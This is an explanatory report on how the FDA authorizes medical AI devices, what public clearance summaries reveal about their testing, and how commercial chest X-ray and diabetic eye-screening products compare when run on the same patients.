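# Authorized medical AI and the research state of the art: gaps in performance, evidence and claims, and the part played by regulatory delay

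## How medical AI is authorized and what a gap could mean

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that draws a clinical conclusion from patient data, for instance by marking a suspected tumour on a scan or moving urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's list. The law treats much of this software as a medical device, like a pacemaker or a thermometer, and a company needs permission before selling it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants this permission; the European Union has its own rules and conformity mark. Researchers don't need permission to publish a new model, so the models in journals can come to differ from the tools in hospitals.

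Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an FDA-cleared tool that reads chest X-rays and warns of a collapsed lung. A journal then reports a newer model that catches more collapsed lungs on its test images and also finds a dozen other conditions. The hospital can't simply switch to the newer model. It is legally a different device, and no company may market it for this purpose, even as an update to the old tool, until the FDA has authorized it. In September 2026, the FDA decided to keep premarket review for radiology AI. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a news report on that decision, said hospitals need strict controls to make sure the version in use matches the one the FDA authorized.

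One product of the newer kind, Aidoc's First Read, analyzes chest X-rays and drafts preliminary report text. Aidoc, a maker of radiology AI, announced in June 2026 that the FDA had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives the product priority in review but does not permit Aidoc to sell it.

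The FDA is keeping the hospital from a better tool only if the new model would also do better on this hospital's patients and somebody has asked the FDA to authorize it. Either condition may be false.

### From intended use to permission

Review starts with what the company says its product is for. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the guidance that explains how the agency reviews most devices, defines the *intended use* as the device's general purpose, while the *indications for use* name the disease and the patients. The FDA determines both from the label that the company proposes. A tool that flags suspected collapsed lungs so that a radiologist looks sooner has a very different use from one that declares X-rays normal so that no radiologist looks at all, even if both run the same model. Under the guidance, some changes need particular attention, including a move from diagnosis to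 screening, from adults to children, or from the hospital to the home.

The FDA classifies devices by risk. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to all devices, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for that type of device, such as a performance standard or monitoring after sale. Class III is for devices that sustain life or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, where neither kind of control gives enough assurance. Most AI devices fall in class II, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). A new type of device starts in class III by default, however harmless it may be, and the company has to get it moved to a lower class.

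The usual way to do so is a 510(k), which takes its name from a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks a *predicate device*, one already legally on the market, and tries to show that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA then works through a chain of questions:

1. Is there a valid predicate?
2. Does the new device have the same intended use?
3. Does it have the same technological characteristics?
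4. If not, do the differences raise questions of safety or effectiveness that did not arise for the predicate?
5. If they raise none, do sound tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one?

Suppose the maker of our hospital's tool replaces one neural network with another. Like the old tool, the new one could miss a collapsed lung or raise a false alarm, so the questions are the same and the company can answer them with test results. Software that writes a whole report is a harder case because it might describe, in fluent and convincing prose, a finding that isn't there. That worry hardly arises for a tool that only raises a flag, so the FDA might decide that the flagging tool is not a proper predicate for the report-writing software.

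When no predicate fits, a company with a low-to-moderate-risk product can make a De Novo request. It must show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a device that succeeds can serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s, including those from competitors. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, for which the company must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

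### What substantial equivalence asks for

Under the 510(k) standard, the FDA compares a new device with a legally marketed one, called the predicate. It relies in part on its earlier decision about the predicate, and it asks for more evidence as the differences between the two devices grow, if those differences could affect safety or effectiveness. The new device does not have to be identical to the predicate or better than it. Any legally marketed class I or II device can serve as a predicate, however old, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the AI devices cleared through this route originate from devices without any AI.

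The standard therefore sets a minimum, based on the level of some older product. A device can pass every question in the chain and still perform much worse than the best published model. The test also allows a company to submit the best model it has.

Not every 510(k) needs a clinical trial. The FDA first considers whether a technical description is enough, then laboratory testing, and may ask for clinical data when these fall short. In 2014 the agency said that one of its review offices asked for clinical data in under 10 percent of 510(k)s, but a different office handled radiology, so the figure is a poor guide to chest X-ray tools. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, object that the comparative standard lets gaps in evidence pass down a chain of predicates. The FDA's rule that bigger differences call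 for more evidence only partly answers this objection, because it covers only what is new about a device. For whatever has stayed the same, the new device relies on the predicate's evidence, even if that evidence is thin.

### Why the model stays fixed

Authorization covers a particular device and limits how the company can change it afterwards. FDA regulations require a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for a major change in intended use.

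An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Retraining on new scans changes these numbers, which can change the output for any patient, including patients whom the old version got right. A company would find it hard to argue that such a change couldn't matter, so companies normally sell a *locked model*, whose parameters stay fixed after authorization and which treats a given scan the same way every time. Locking a model also makes sense apart from the law, because a measurement of how often it catches a collapsed lung applies only to the parameters that were tested. If they change, someone has to measure again.

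A company can still improve a locked model. It can file another 510(k), or conclude that a minor software change doesn't need one, using the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) as guidance. It can also get permission in advance for specified changes through a predetermined change control plan. Each route takes a decision by the company and some paperwork, neither of which is needed to improve a model in a research laboratory.

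### How many devices there are

The FDA's public list of authorized AI devices had 1,357 entries on December 5, 2025, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, and 1,059 of them (78 percent) were in radiology. By September 2026 the total was 1,614, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), with 1,230 (76 percent) in radiology. Of the 1,614, 1,553 (96 percent) had come through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. The FDA uses "approved" only for the 21 PMA devices, though headlines apply the word more broadly.

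According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the newest total comes from the FDA's update of September 4, 2026, which covers decisions up to June 29. By date of decision, authorizations rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025, with another 181 in the first half of 2026. Differences between successive totals are a less reliable guide to growth because the FDA adds many devices to the list well after authorizing them. The 2025 year-end total of 1,451 was 94 higher than the early December count, but trackers found only 72 AI clearances in the whole last quarter of that year.

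The list is also incomplete. The agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications, and it warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. It is skewed toward imaging, so conclusions about FDA-authorized AI are largely about software that analyzes images. A July 2026 study in the journal Cureus found growth mostly in "image-rich diagnostic specialties", with little in many fields that make up much of American medical practice, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

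Much clinical AI is not on the list because the law does not count it as a device. Since 2016 a federal statute has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that it does not analyze medical images and that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Scheduling and billing tools don't count as devices either. Failures of such software are not direct evidence about FDA review, because the FDA never reviewed it. Writers don't always distinguish this software from cleared devices. For example, Abulibdeh and colleagues illustrate the dangers of poorly validated cleared devices partly with the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool inside hospital record software that reached hospitals without FDA clearance. The argument that the FDA should have reviewed such a tool is about which software should be regulated, and it calls for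 a different remedy from a complaint about slow or lax review.

Mesko found no authorized device that used generative AI, the kind that writes text, as of September 2026. The previous month, the FDA (2026) had issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess and monitor such devices.

### Measuring accuracy

Comparing models requires a measure, and the common ones are easy to confuse. Suppose the chest X-ray tool gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above 0.5. Of ten patients, four have a collapsed lung, and their images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six patients' images score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

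*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags, here three of four, or 75 percent. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here five of six, or 83 percent. The company can increase one by accepting a decrease in the other. If it lowers the cutoff to 0.25, the tool flags all four collapsed lungs, but it also flags two healthy cases instead of one, and specificity falls to 67 percent.

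The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four diseased and six healthy patients make 24 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patients' images that scored 0.9 and 0.8 scored higher than all six healthy ones, the image that scored 0.6 was higher than five, and the image that scored 0.3 was higher than four. The diseased patient therefore scored higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

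At a second hospital with similar patients but older X-ray machines, the same tool might give scores that are all a fifth lower. The order of the patients would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.875. But the score of 0.6 would fall to 0.48, just under the cutoff of 0.5, and the tool would catch only two of the four collapsed lungs. The AUC alone would not reveal this drop, because it does not depend on the cutoff, while the flags a doctor sees do. *External validation*, which means testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data, is meant to catch such problems.

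### Three different gaps

The claim that medical AI lags behind the state of the art can mean several things. One is that authorized products are less accurate than the best research models on the same task and patients, which this section calls the *performance gap*. Measuring it requires running both on the same images, with the same standard for who is ill. Comparing published figures is not enough. If an authorized product has an AUC of 0.88 in a busy emergency department and a research model has 0.95 on clean images from the university that built it, we can't tell from those figures whether the difference comes from the models or from the patients.

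A second complaint is that nobody has tested what a doctor needs to know, such as whether the tool works on portable X-rays, or whether patients do any better when the hospital uses it. Finding this *evidence gap* means going through the record of what companies and researchers have tested. Lin and colleagues did so for 691 devices authorized up to July 2023 and found a sensitivity figure in only 24 percent of the FDA's public summaries. The other devices may still be accurate, and their makers may have measured sensitivity, since the FDA states that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. A doctor choosing a product lacks the information either way, but whether sensitivity was unmeasured or just unreported matters a great deal when judging the quality of FDA review. Research models also have evidence gaps, often larger ones, if their only support is a single paper on a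 single hospital's scans.

The third complaint, about sellers, concerns the *claims gap*, the difference between what a company says about its product and what the FDA authorized or anyone measured. Finding one means comparing the company's advertising with the authorized indications and the test results. A mediocre device has no claims gap if its advertising is accurate, but an excellent one can have a large gap, for example if the FDA cleared it to help radiologists prioritize cases and the company advertises it as making diagnoses.

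Even if someone finds a performance gap, premarket review may not have caused it. To find out, we need to know when the better model was ready, when a company submitted it, when the FDA decided, and when the hospital installed it. If the model was with the FDA for most of that time, review is the likely cause. If the company took two years to submit it, or never did, the company is more likely responsible, though the expected cost of review may have been one of its reasons for waiting.

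## What clearance files reveal about testing before sale

Most of what outsiders know about testing before sale comes from short documents written by the companies. A 510(k) application normally includes a public summary, which the FDA posts online once it has cleared the device. Several research groups have read hundreds of these summaries and counted how often companies described a clinical study, gave the number of patients or reported an accuracy figure. These counts may understate how much testing was done, because a company may have left a test out of its summary.

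### What a summary contains

eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, a page from the online edition of the federal regulations, lists what a company must include. It has to name the predicate, describe the device and how it works, state the intended use, and compare the new technology with the old. If the case for equivalence also rests on performance data, the company adds a "brief discussion" of its nonclinical tests and another of its clinical tests. The clinical part covers, "where applicable", the people on whom the company tested the device and the results for safety or effectiveness. Last comes the company's conclusion that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and performs at least as well.

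The regulation dates from 1992 and was amended in 1994. It does not specifically require companies to report sensitivity, the number of hospitals, the race of the patients or the data used to train a model, so a company can leave all of these out and still comply.

FDA reviewers see much more than the public summary of a device, but outsiders rarely do. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) describes a search engine built for the FDA's list of AI devices, which then had 1,247 entries. The agency had released the whole submission for about 1 percent of them under the Freedom of Information Act, with trade secrets blacked out. For the rest, Kavishwar and Lotter had to work from the summary.

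### How researchers code the summaries

The summaries have no standard layout. Some companies describe their tests in a few sentences and others in several pages, so researchers first have to decide what counts as an answer. Lin and colleagues wrote a codebook, a fixed list of questions with defined answers. Six of the researchers then read the summaries and resolved disagreements by discussion.

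Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to read 1,227 summaries. They checked its output against 130 summaries that people had coded for an earlier study. The model's coding matched the human coding on whether a study was prospective in 97 percent of cases, and on the exact number of test sites in 82 percent. On a second set of 78 devices, human coders agreed with each other 91 percent of the time. Differences of a few percentage points between censuses may therefore come from the coding.

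### How many companies report a clinical study

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 (55.9 percent). For 218 devices (24.1 percent) the company stated that it had done no such study, and for the other 180 (19.9 percent) the researchers couldn't tell. Li and colleagues used a language model and found a mention of clinical testing in 54 percent of summaries, a similar share despite the very different method.

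Of the 505 studies, 193 (38.2 percent) were retrospective, meaning that the company used existing data, such as stored scans. Another 41 (8.1 percent) were prospective, meaning that researchers enrolled patients and collected new data for the study. Only 12 (2.4 percent) were randomized trials. Companies did not report the design of the remaining 259, just over half.

A retrospective study is a reasonable way to measure the accuracy of software that reads images. The scans already exist, doctors know which patients were ill, and a locked model gives the same output on a stored scan as on a new one. But such a study can't show what doctors do with the output, and the stored scans may be cleaner than those a busy hospital produces. Windecker and colleagues point out that some products on the list, such as software that generates work lists, may not need a clinical study.

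### How large the studies are and whom they include

In their census of 691 devices, Lin and colleagues found that 46.7 percent of summaries gave no study design, 53.3 percent gave no sample size and 95.5 percent gave no demographic information. Where companies gave a sample size, the median was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. The missing figure is labelled "training sample size" in the abstract but treated as the number of study participants in the results section, so 300 is probably the size of a typical test. Only 18 percent of summaries gave the number of test sites, and the median was four.

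A test on 300 patients can be large enough or far too small, depending on how many of them have the condition the tool is meant to detect. If 150 have a collapsed lung and the tool flags 135 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit this result, runs from 84 to 94 percent. If only 30 have a collapsed lung and the tool flags 27 of them, measured sensitivity is still 90 percent, but the interval widens to 74 to 97 percent. Results for women over 70 would then be based on only a few cases.

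The demographic figure seems to cover a narrow category, since all 31 devices that met Lin and colleagues' criterion had data on the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities. Companies report sex and age more often. Of the 505 clinical studies that Windecker and colleagues found, 28.7 percent had information on sex subgroups and 23.2 percent on age subgroups.

An accuracy figure also depends on how the company decided which patients were really ill, known as the ground truth. If a single radiologist's reading is the standard, a tool that repeats that radiologist's misses will be scored as correct on those cases. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) checked how ground truth was defined in the files of 98 computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage devices. For 56 (57 percent), the company gave no definition. For another 27 it referred to experts without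 giving their qualifications, and for seven it used biopsies. No company published the instructions it had given to the people who labelled its images.

### Evidence of trustworthiness

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in health care:

- fairness: whether performance differs between groups of patients
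- universality: whether the device works at other sites and on other equipment
- traceability: whether records exist that would allow an audit
- usability: whether the makers studied how clinicians work with it
- robustness: whether results hold up under noise or repeated scans
- explainability: whether users can see what an output is based on

They downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, searched them for keywords, and had seven researchers judge whether each hit was real evidence or a passing mention. They then dropped 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and analyzed the other 519. Of these, 57.6 percent had evidence of robustness, 33.5 percent of universality, 26.2 percent of usability, 25.0 percent of fairness, 8.3 percent of traceability and 3.5 percent of explainability. No summary had evidence on all six principles, and 24.7 percent had no evidence on any of them.

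If we put the 586 back in the denominator and count them as having no evidence, the share with none rises from 25 to 65 percent, and the share with evidence of robustness falls from 58 to 27 percent. But the principles don't matter equally for every device. A radiologist may want to know which region of a scan led a tool to suspect cancer, but it is less clear what an explanation would add to software that removes noise from an image.

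### How weak testing can pass down a chain of predicates

Every 510(k) applicant names a predicate, so researchers can trace a device's chain of predicates from one file to the next, as Youssef and colleagues did for their 98 devices. They found no mismatch in function between device and predicate among the 67 triage tools and the six that only detect findings. The other 25, which make or support a diagnosis, all trace back to two De Novo devices. Some companies in this group had compared their product with one for a quite different disease.

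One of the two ancestors, OsteoDetect, finds bone fractures. It was the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara became the most common predicate for later breast cancer tools and an ancestor of a prostate cancer tool. OsteoDetect also led, through later fracture detectors, to a device for collapsed lungs. The other ancestor, QuantX, looks for breast lesions. Its descendants include EchoGo Pro, which detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound and whose predicate was a tool for breast ultrasound. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026), a review of products for intensive care, lists three more devices whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

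Weak testing passes more easily between other products than between these pairs, even though these pairs look alarming. Tests on fractures can't show that a breast cancer tool works, so its maker presumably had to submit results on mammograms. But the fracture detector can't provide a benchmark, because its sensitivity for broken bones doesn't indicate how many cancers a mammography tool should catch.

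Weak testing is more easily repeated from one device to the next when the devices are similar. For example, a company might get a collapsed-lung detector cleared after testing it on 300 patients, none of whom were imaged with a portable X-ray machine. A second company might then build a similar detector and show that it does about as well on similar patients. Since the two products hardly differ, the FDA would have little reason to ask for anything new. If a third company then compared its product with the second, all three could meet the standard without ever being tested on portable X-rays.

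Accuracy could slip in the same way. Each company compares its device with its own predicate and need not compare it with the first device in the chain. With 150 ill patients, a company can't reliably tell a detector that catches 90 percent of cases from one that catches 87 percent, so small losses could add up over several generations. The rules allow this, but none of the censuses measured accuracy along a chain, and companies also have commercial reasons to improve on older products.

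*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 and identified the main predicate for 155. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, though the oldest dated from 2006. Companies used 141 different predicates, of which 50 (35 percent) were not on the FDA's AI list, but some of these may contain AI because the list is incomplete. Windecker and colleagues add that a company may choose a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

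### Unreported or untested

In the censuses, a test that a company left out of its summary looks the same as one it never ran, and most of the censuses acknowledge this. Salih and colleagues warn that missing evidence does not establish that a device fails a principle. Abulibdeh and colleagues, among the sharper critics of FDA clearance, grant that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

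Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, argue that critics often confuse how rigorously a company tests its device with how much of that testing the public can see. In *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, Carey reports their view that nearly all AI devices that take measurements from images have probably been tested on clinical data, whether or not the summary mentions it. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites that weren't used to train the model, and from patients similar to those the device is meant for. Lotter also said that companies disclose less when they file a new 510(k) for a modified device. That would lower the census figures, because censuses such as the one by Lin and colleagues count each clearance separately.

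Unlike most critics, Diab and Lotter know the process from the inside. But they only "suspect" that their claim is true, and they are generalizing from the submissions they have worked on. They also note that FDA guidance seems to allow clearance of some measurement tools based on tests with phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for patients, and they want the agency to remove that option for AI.

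Windecker and colleagues found that companies reported a prospective study, randomized or not, for 53 of the 903 devices, or 6 percent. For another 439, the companies either left out the study design or did not make clear whether they had done a clinical study. The share of devices tested prospectively could therefore, in principle, be anywhere from 6 to 54 percent.

The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. A prospective study costs far more than running software on stored scans, and a company that has paid for one has every reason to mention it, so a file that doesn't mention one is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one. Searches outside the FDA's files also suggest a low figure. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13 of their 98 devices, including just two prospective studies, and Abulibdeh and colleagues also found few in their census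 of registered trials. The omission of a routine detail tells us little, because a company has less to gain from mentioning, for example, that its scans came from three hospitals if the FDA expects this of everybody.

A researcher could compare each full submission that the FDA has released with its summary and count the tests that the company left out of the summary. Only about a dozen full submissions have been released, and they are not a random sample.

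Outsiders currently can't infer from a thin summary that a device is inaccurate, and they can't safely infer much from a good accuracy figure either. Windecker and colleagues found that most reported values were above 0.80, but companies had reported sensitivity for only 183 devices, and those with disappointing results may have been less inclined to publish them. The firmest finding about testing itself is that companies stated they had done no clinical study for 24 percent of devices, though a company might count a test on stored scans as nonclinical.

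Journals fill only part of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, found 545 validation studies, of which 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group. Even less information is public in Europe. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so most AI devices have none. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 products, and the results ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent of the possible points. It found the source of the training data for only five products.

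### Whether reporting has improved

Recent summaries are better in some respects and worse in others.

| What companies reported | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at several sites | about 20% at first | over 50% by 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| A prospective study | about 10% | about 10% | Li and colleagues |
| Race or ethnicity of patients | 3.6% up to 2023 | 15.5% in 2024 | Almarie and colleagues |
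| Results by patient group | 2.5% before 2021 | 19.3% since | Lin and colleagues |
| Evidence on fairness | 12.8% in 2021 | 33.5% in 2025 | Salih and colleagues |
| Evidence on usability | 36.2% in 2021 | 16.2% in 2025 | Salih and colleagues |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% before 2021 | 13.4% since | Lin and colleagues |

The clearest gains are in information about where companies tested their devices and on whom. Sensitivity figures have also become more common. Almarie and colleagues found them in 32 percent of summaries from 2024, compared with 24 percent in Lin and colleagues' older set. Five out of six summaries from 2024 still lacked the patients' race or ethnicity. The rise in multi-site testing could also reflect fuller reporting of what companies were already doing.

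The share of prospective studies has barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the FDA requires such studies mainly for certain kinds of device or routes to market. Salih and colleagues also found no overall trend. The odds that a summary had evidence on at least three of their six principles rose by an estimated 2 percent a year, with a confidence interval from a 12 percent fall to a 19 percent rise. Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with a peer-reviewed publication fell from 43.7 percent to 31.9 percent after 2021, though part of that drop may be because newer products have had less time to appear in journals.

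Diab and Lotter propose that the FDA require companies to fill in a checklist on performance testing in every 510(k) summary, and that a third party keep a database of test results. If the checklist had a line for portable X-rays, a company that had never tested its detector on them would have to disclose that, and a hospital could consider it before buying.

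## Marketed products tested on the same patients

Published accuracy figures for two marketed products are no easier to compare than those for a product and a research model, because each company chooses its own patients, cutoff and standard for deciding who is ill. Some researchers have therefore run several products on the same images and scored them against the same diagnoses.

A tool can look better or worse depending on which patients it is tested on. Family doctors mostly order chest X-rays to rule out lung cancer, according to the *Committee discussion* on AI for chest X-rays from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on new technology. Inpatients and emergency patients may have more disease, at a later stage, when it is easier to see.

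The chance that a flagged patient has the disease also depends on how common the disease is. If 14 in 1,000 patients have cancer, a tool with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent flags 11 of them and 99 patients without cancer, so a flagged patient has a 10 percent chance of having cancer. If 200 in 1,000 have cancer, the same tool flags 160 of them and 80 patients without cancer, and the chance rises to 67 percent.

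Results also depend on how a study decides which patients are ill. Maiter, Hocking, Matthews and colleagues (2023) tested one product on X-rays from UK primary care in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 54.5 percent and its specificity 83.2 percent. By that standard, a tool gets no credit for finding a cancer that the radiologist missed, so we can't compare these figures with those from a test that used confirmed diagnoses.

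### Seven products for lung cancer

Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals then led a larger test that did use confirmed diagnoses, published in *Radiology* in May 2026. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* reports that the test used consecutive chest X-rays from 5,235 adults, one per patient. Primary care had referred them for any reason between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers identified who had cancer from the hospital lung cancer team's records up to August 2021. The products had to find the tumours in the 72 patients (1.4 percent) whose cancer was visible on the X-ray, at least in hindsight.

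The seven products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, ChestView, InferRead DR Chest, TechCare Chest, ChestEye, qXR and Rayscape CXR. All had the European CE mark, but only qXR had FDA clearance, according to Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*.

The table gives the range across products. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have cancer, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't.

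| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% (calculated) |
| Negative predictive value | 98.7% | 99.7% | about 99.4% (calculated) |
| Overall accuracy | 58.7% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

Among 1,000 such patients, about 14 have a visible cancer. The most sensitive product would find 11 of these cancers, the least sensitive 3, and radiologists 8. The least specific product would raise about 405 false alarms, compared with 16 for the most specific and 14 for the radiologists.

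No product had both the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity. A product with both would have classified 98.1 percent of patients correctly, but none of those tested exceeded 97.5 percent.

Products with more false alarms did not always find more cancers. The published ranges don't show which result belongs to which product, but the lowest specificity, accuracy and predictive values all fit a single product that flagged about 2,150 patients and found about 32 of the 72 cancers. The radiologists found 43. A patient flagged by this product had a 1.5 percent chance of having a visible cancer, barely above the 1.4 percent average for everyone in the study. The test design may partly explain this result, because the products sort their findings into different categories and the researchers had to decide which categories counted as a tumour.

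Different cutoffs explain only part of the spread. AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 among the six products that gave each image a score, and these products differed in 9 of 15 pairings. The small number of cancers does not explain the gap in sensitivity either. With 72 cases, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 67 to 86 percent for the most sensitive product and 13 to 32 percent for the least sensitive.

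When the researchers scored the products against the radiologists' reports, the AUCs were close, from 0.81 to 0.88, and the products differed in only 4 of 15 pairings. A buyer relying on that kind of test would have missed much of the difference in how well the products find confirmed cancers.

The products also differed in which patients they flagged. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A product that flags 2 percent of patients can't agree closely with one that flags 41 percent, but the products also differed on some clear cases. Three products marked nothing on the X-ray of an 86-year-old woman with a classic sign of cancer, and another outlined the right area but labelled it a collapsed segment of lung.

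Maiter and colleagues estimated the cost of false alarms if every flagged patient went straight to a CT scan. The products would have led to between 10 and 2,039 more false alarms than the radiologists' reports, at a cost of £1,200 to £244,000 for these 5,235 patients.

The comparison with radiologists probably favours the radiologists somewhat. Their reports helped decide which patients doctors investigated. A cancer that nobody had diagnosed by August 2021 counted as absent, so a product that spotted it would have been marked wrong. In addition, seven chest specialists wrote 91 percent of the reports, and radiologists at a hospital without such specialists might do worse.

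A hospital can't use the study to pick a product, because the researchers anonymized the results, according to RT Medical, an imaging software vendor.

### Other tests on chest images

An earlier study, led by Plesner, compared four marketed products with 72 radiologists on 2,040 adult chest X-rays. The radiologists were better at telling whether three common lung diseases were present, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). The products missed findings about as often as the radiologists did but raised more false alarms. The worst results were for airspace disease, the often vague clouding that pneumonia and other conditions cause. In AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI*, Plesner said that the AI reported it where there was none "five to six out of 10 times".

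According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also concluded that the products, like radiologists, do worse on subtle findings. A product that scores well on large, obvious abnormalities can therefore score much worse on early disease. Unlike the software, the radiologists in this study had access to side views, earlier images and clinical information.

In *Comparison of commercial AI software performance* (2024), van Leeuwen and colleagues tested seven named products for finding lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on the X-rays of 386 patients. They gave their human readers no clinical information, and the software did better more often. Four of the seven products beat the radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Whether AI "beats radiologists" thus depends partly on what information the radiologists have, though this matters less when comparing products with each other.

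Two smaller studies each compared two products. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* used CT scans as the reference standard for 1,707 chest X-rays. One product was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific for all three. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* tested two products for detecting nodules on the CT scans of 102 patients. The products found 80 and 89 percent of the nodules, with five to eight false marks per scan. Two radiologists found 90 and 94 percent, with about two to four false marks per scan.

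### Eight products for diabetic eye screening

The largest comparison comes from eye care. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. England invites people with diabetes to regular screening, where trained graders examine photographs of their eyes. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) asked whether software could do the first round of grading, so that human graders would only need to examine the images it flags.

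The researchers invited 25 vendors, and eight submitted software. They ran it on a secure server, using 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The vendors had not trained their software on these images and could not see the human grades. The final human grade was the standard for judging the software. The researchers published the results under the products' names, unlike the Sheffield results.

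| Product | Patients needing referral that it flagged | Other patients that it flagged | Most advanced disease that it flagged | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 97.1% | 28.3% |
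| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 97.7% | 32.7% |

Much of this is a trade-off between missed patients and work for human graders. Of every 1,000 visits, about 120 involve a patient who needs referral. NEC would miss about 2 of these patients and MONA about 19, but NEC would leave 735 visits for human graders and MONA only 228. A screening service short of graders might reasonably choose differently from one with enough.

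Some products are better than others, though. EyeArt caught more cases than EyeCheckup with far fewer false alarms, and it also did better on the most advanced disease. Remidio and DRISTi caught almost the same share of patients who needed referral, but DRISTi flagged more than twice as many patients who didn't.

The products differed much less on the most advanced cases, which are the most dangerous to miss because they can quickly lead to blindness. All eight flagged at least 95.8 percent of these cases. Human first graders had referred 96.4 percent of a similar group, patients with active disease of this kind. The products differed mainly on patients with mild retinopathy and damage near the centre of the retina, where sensitivity ranged from 79.5 to 98.3 percent.

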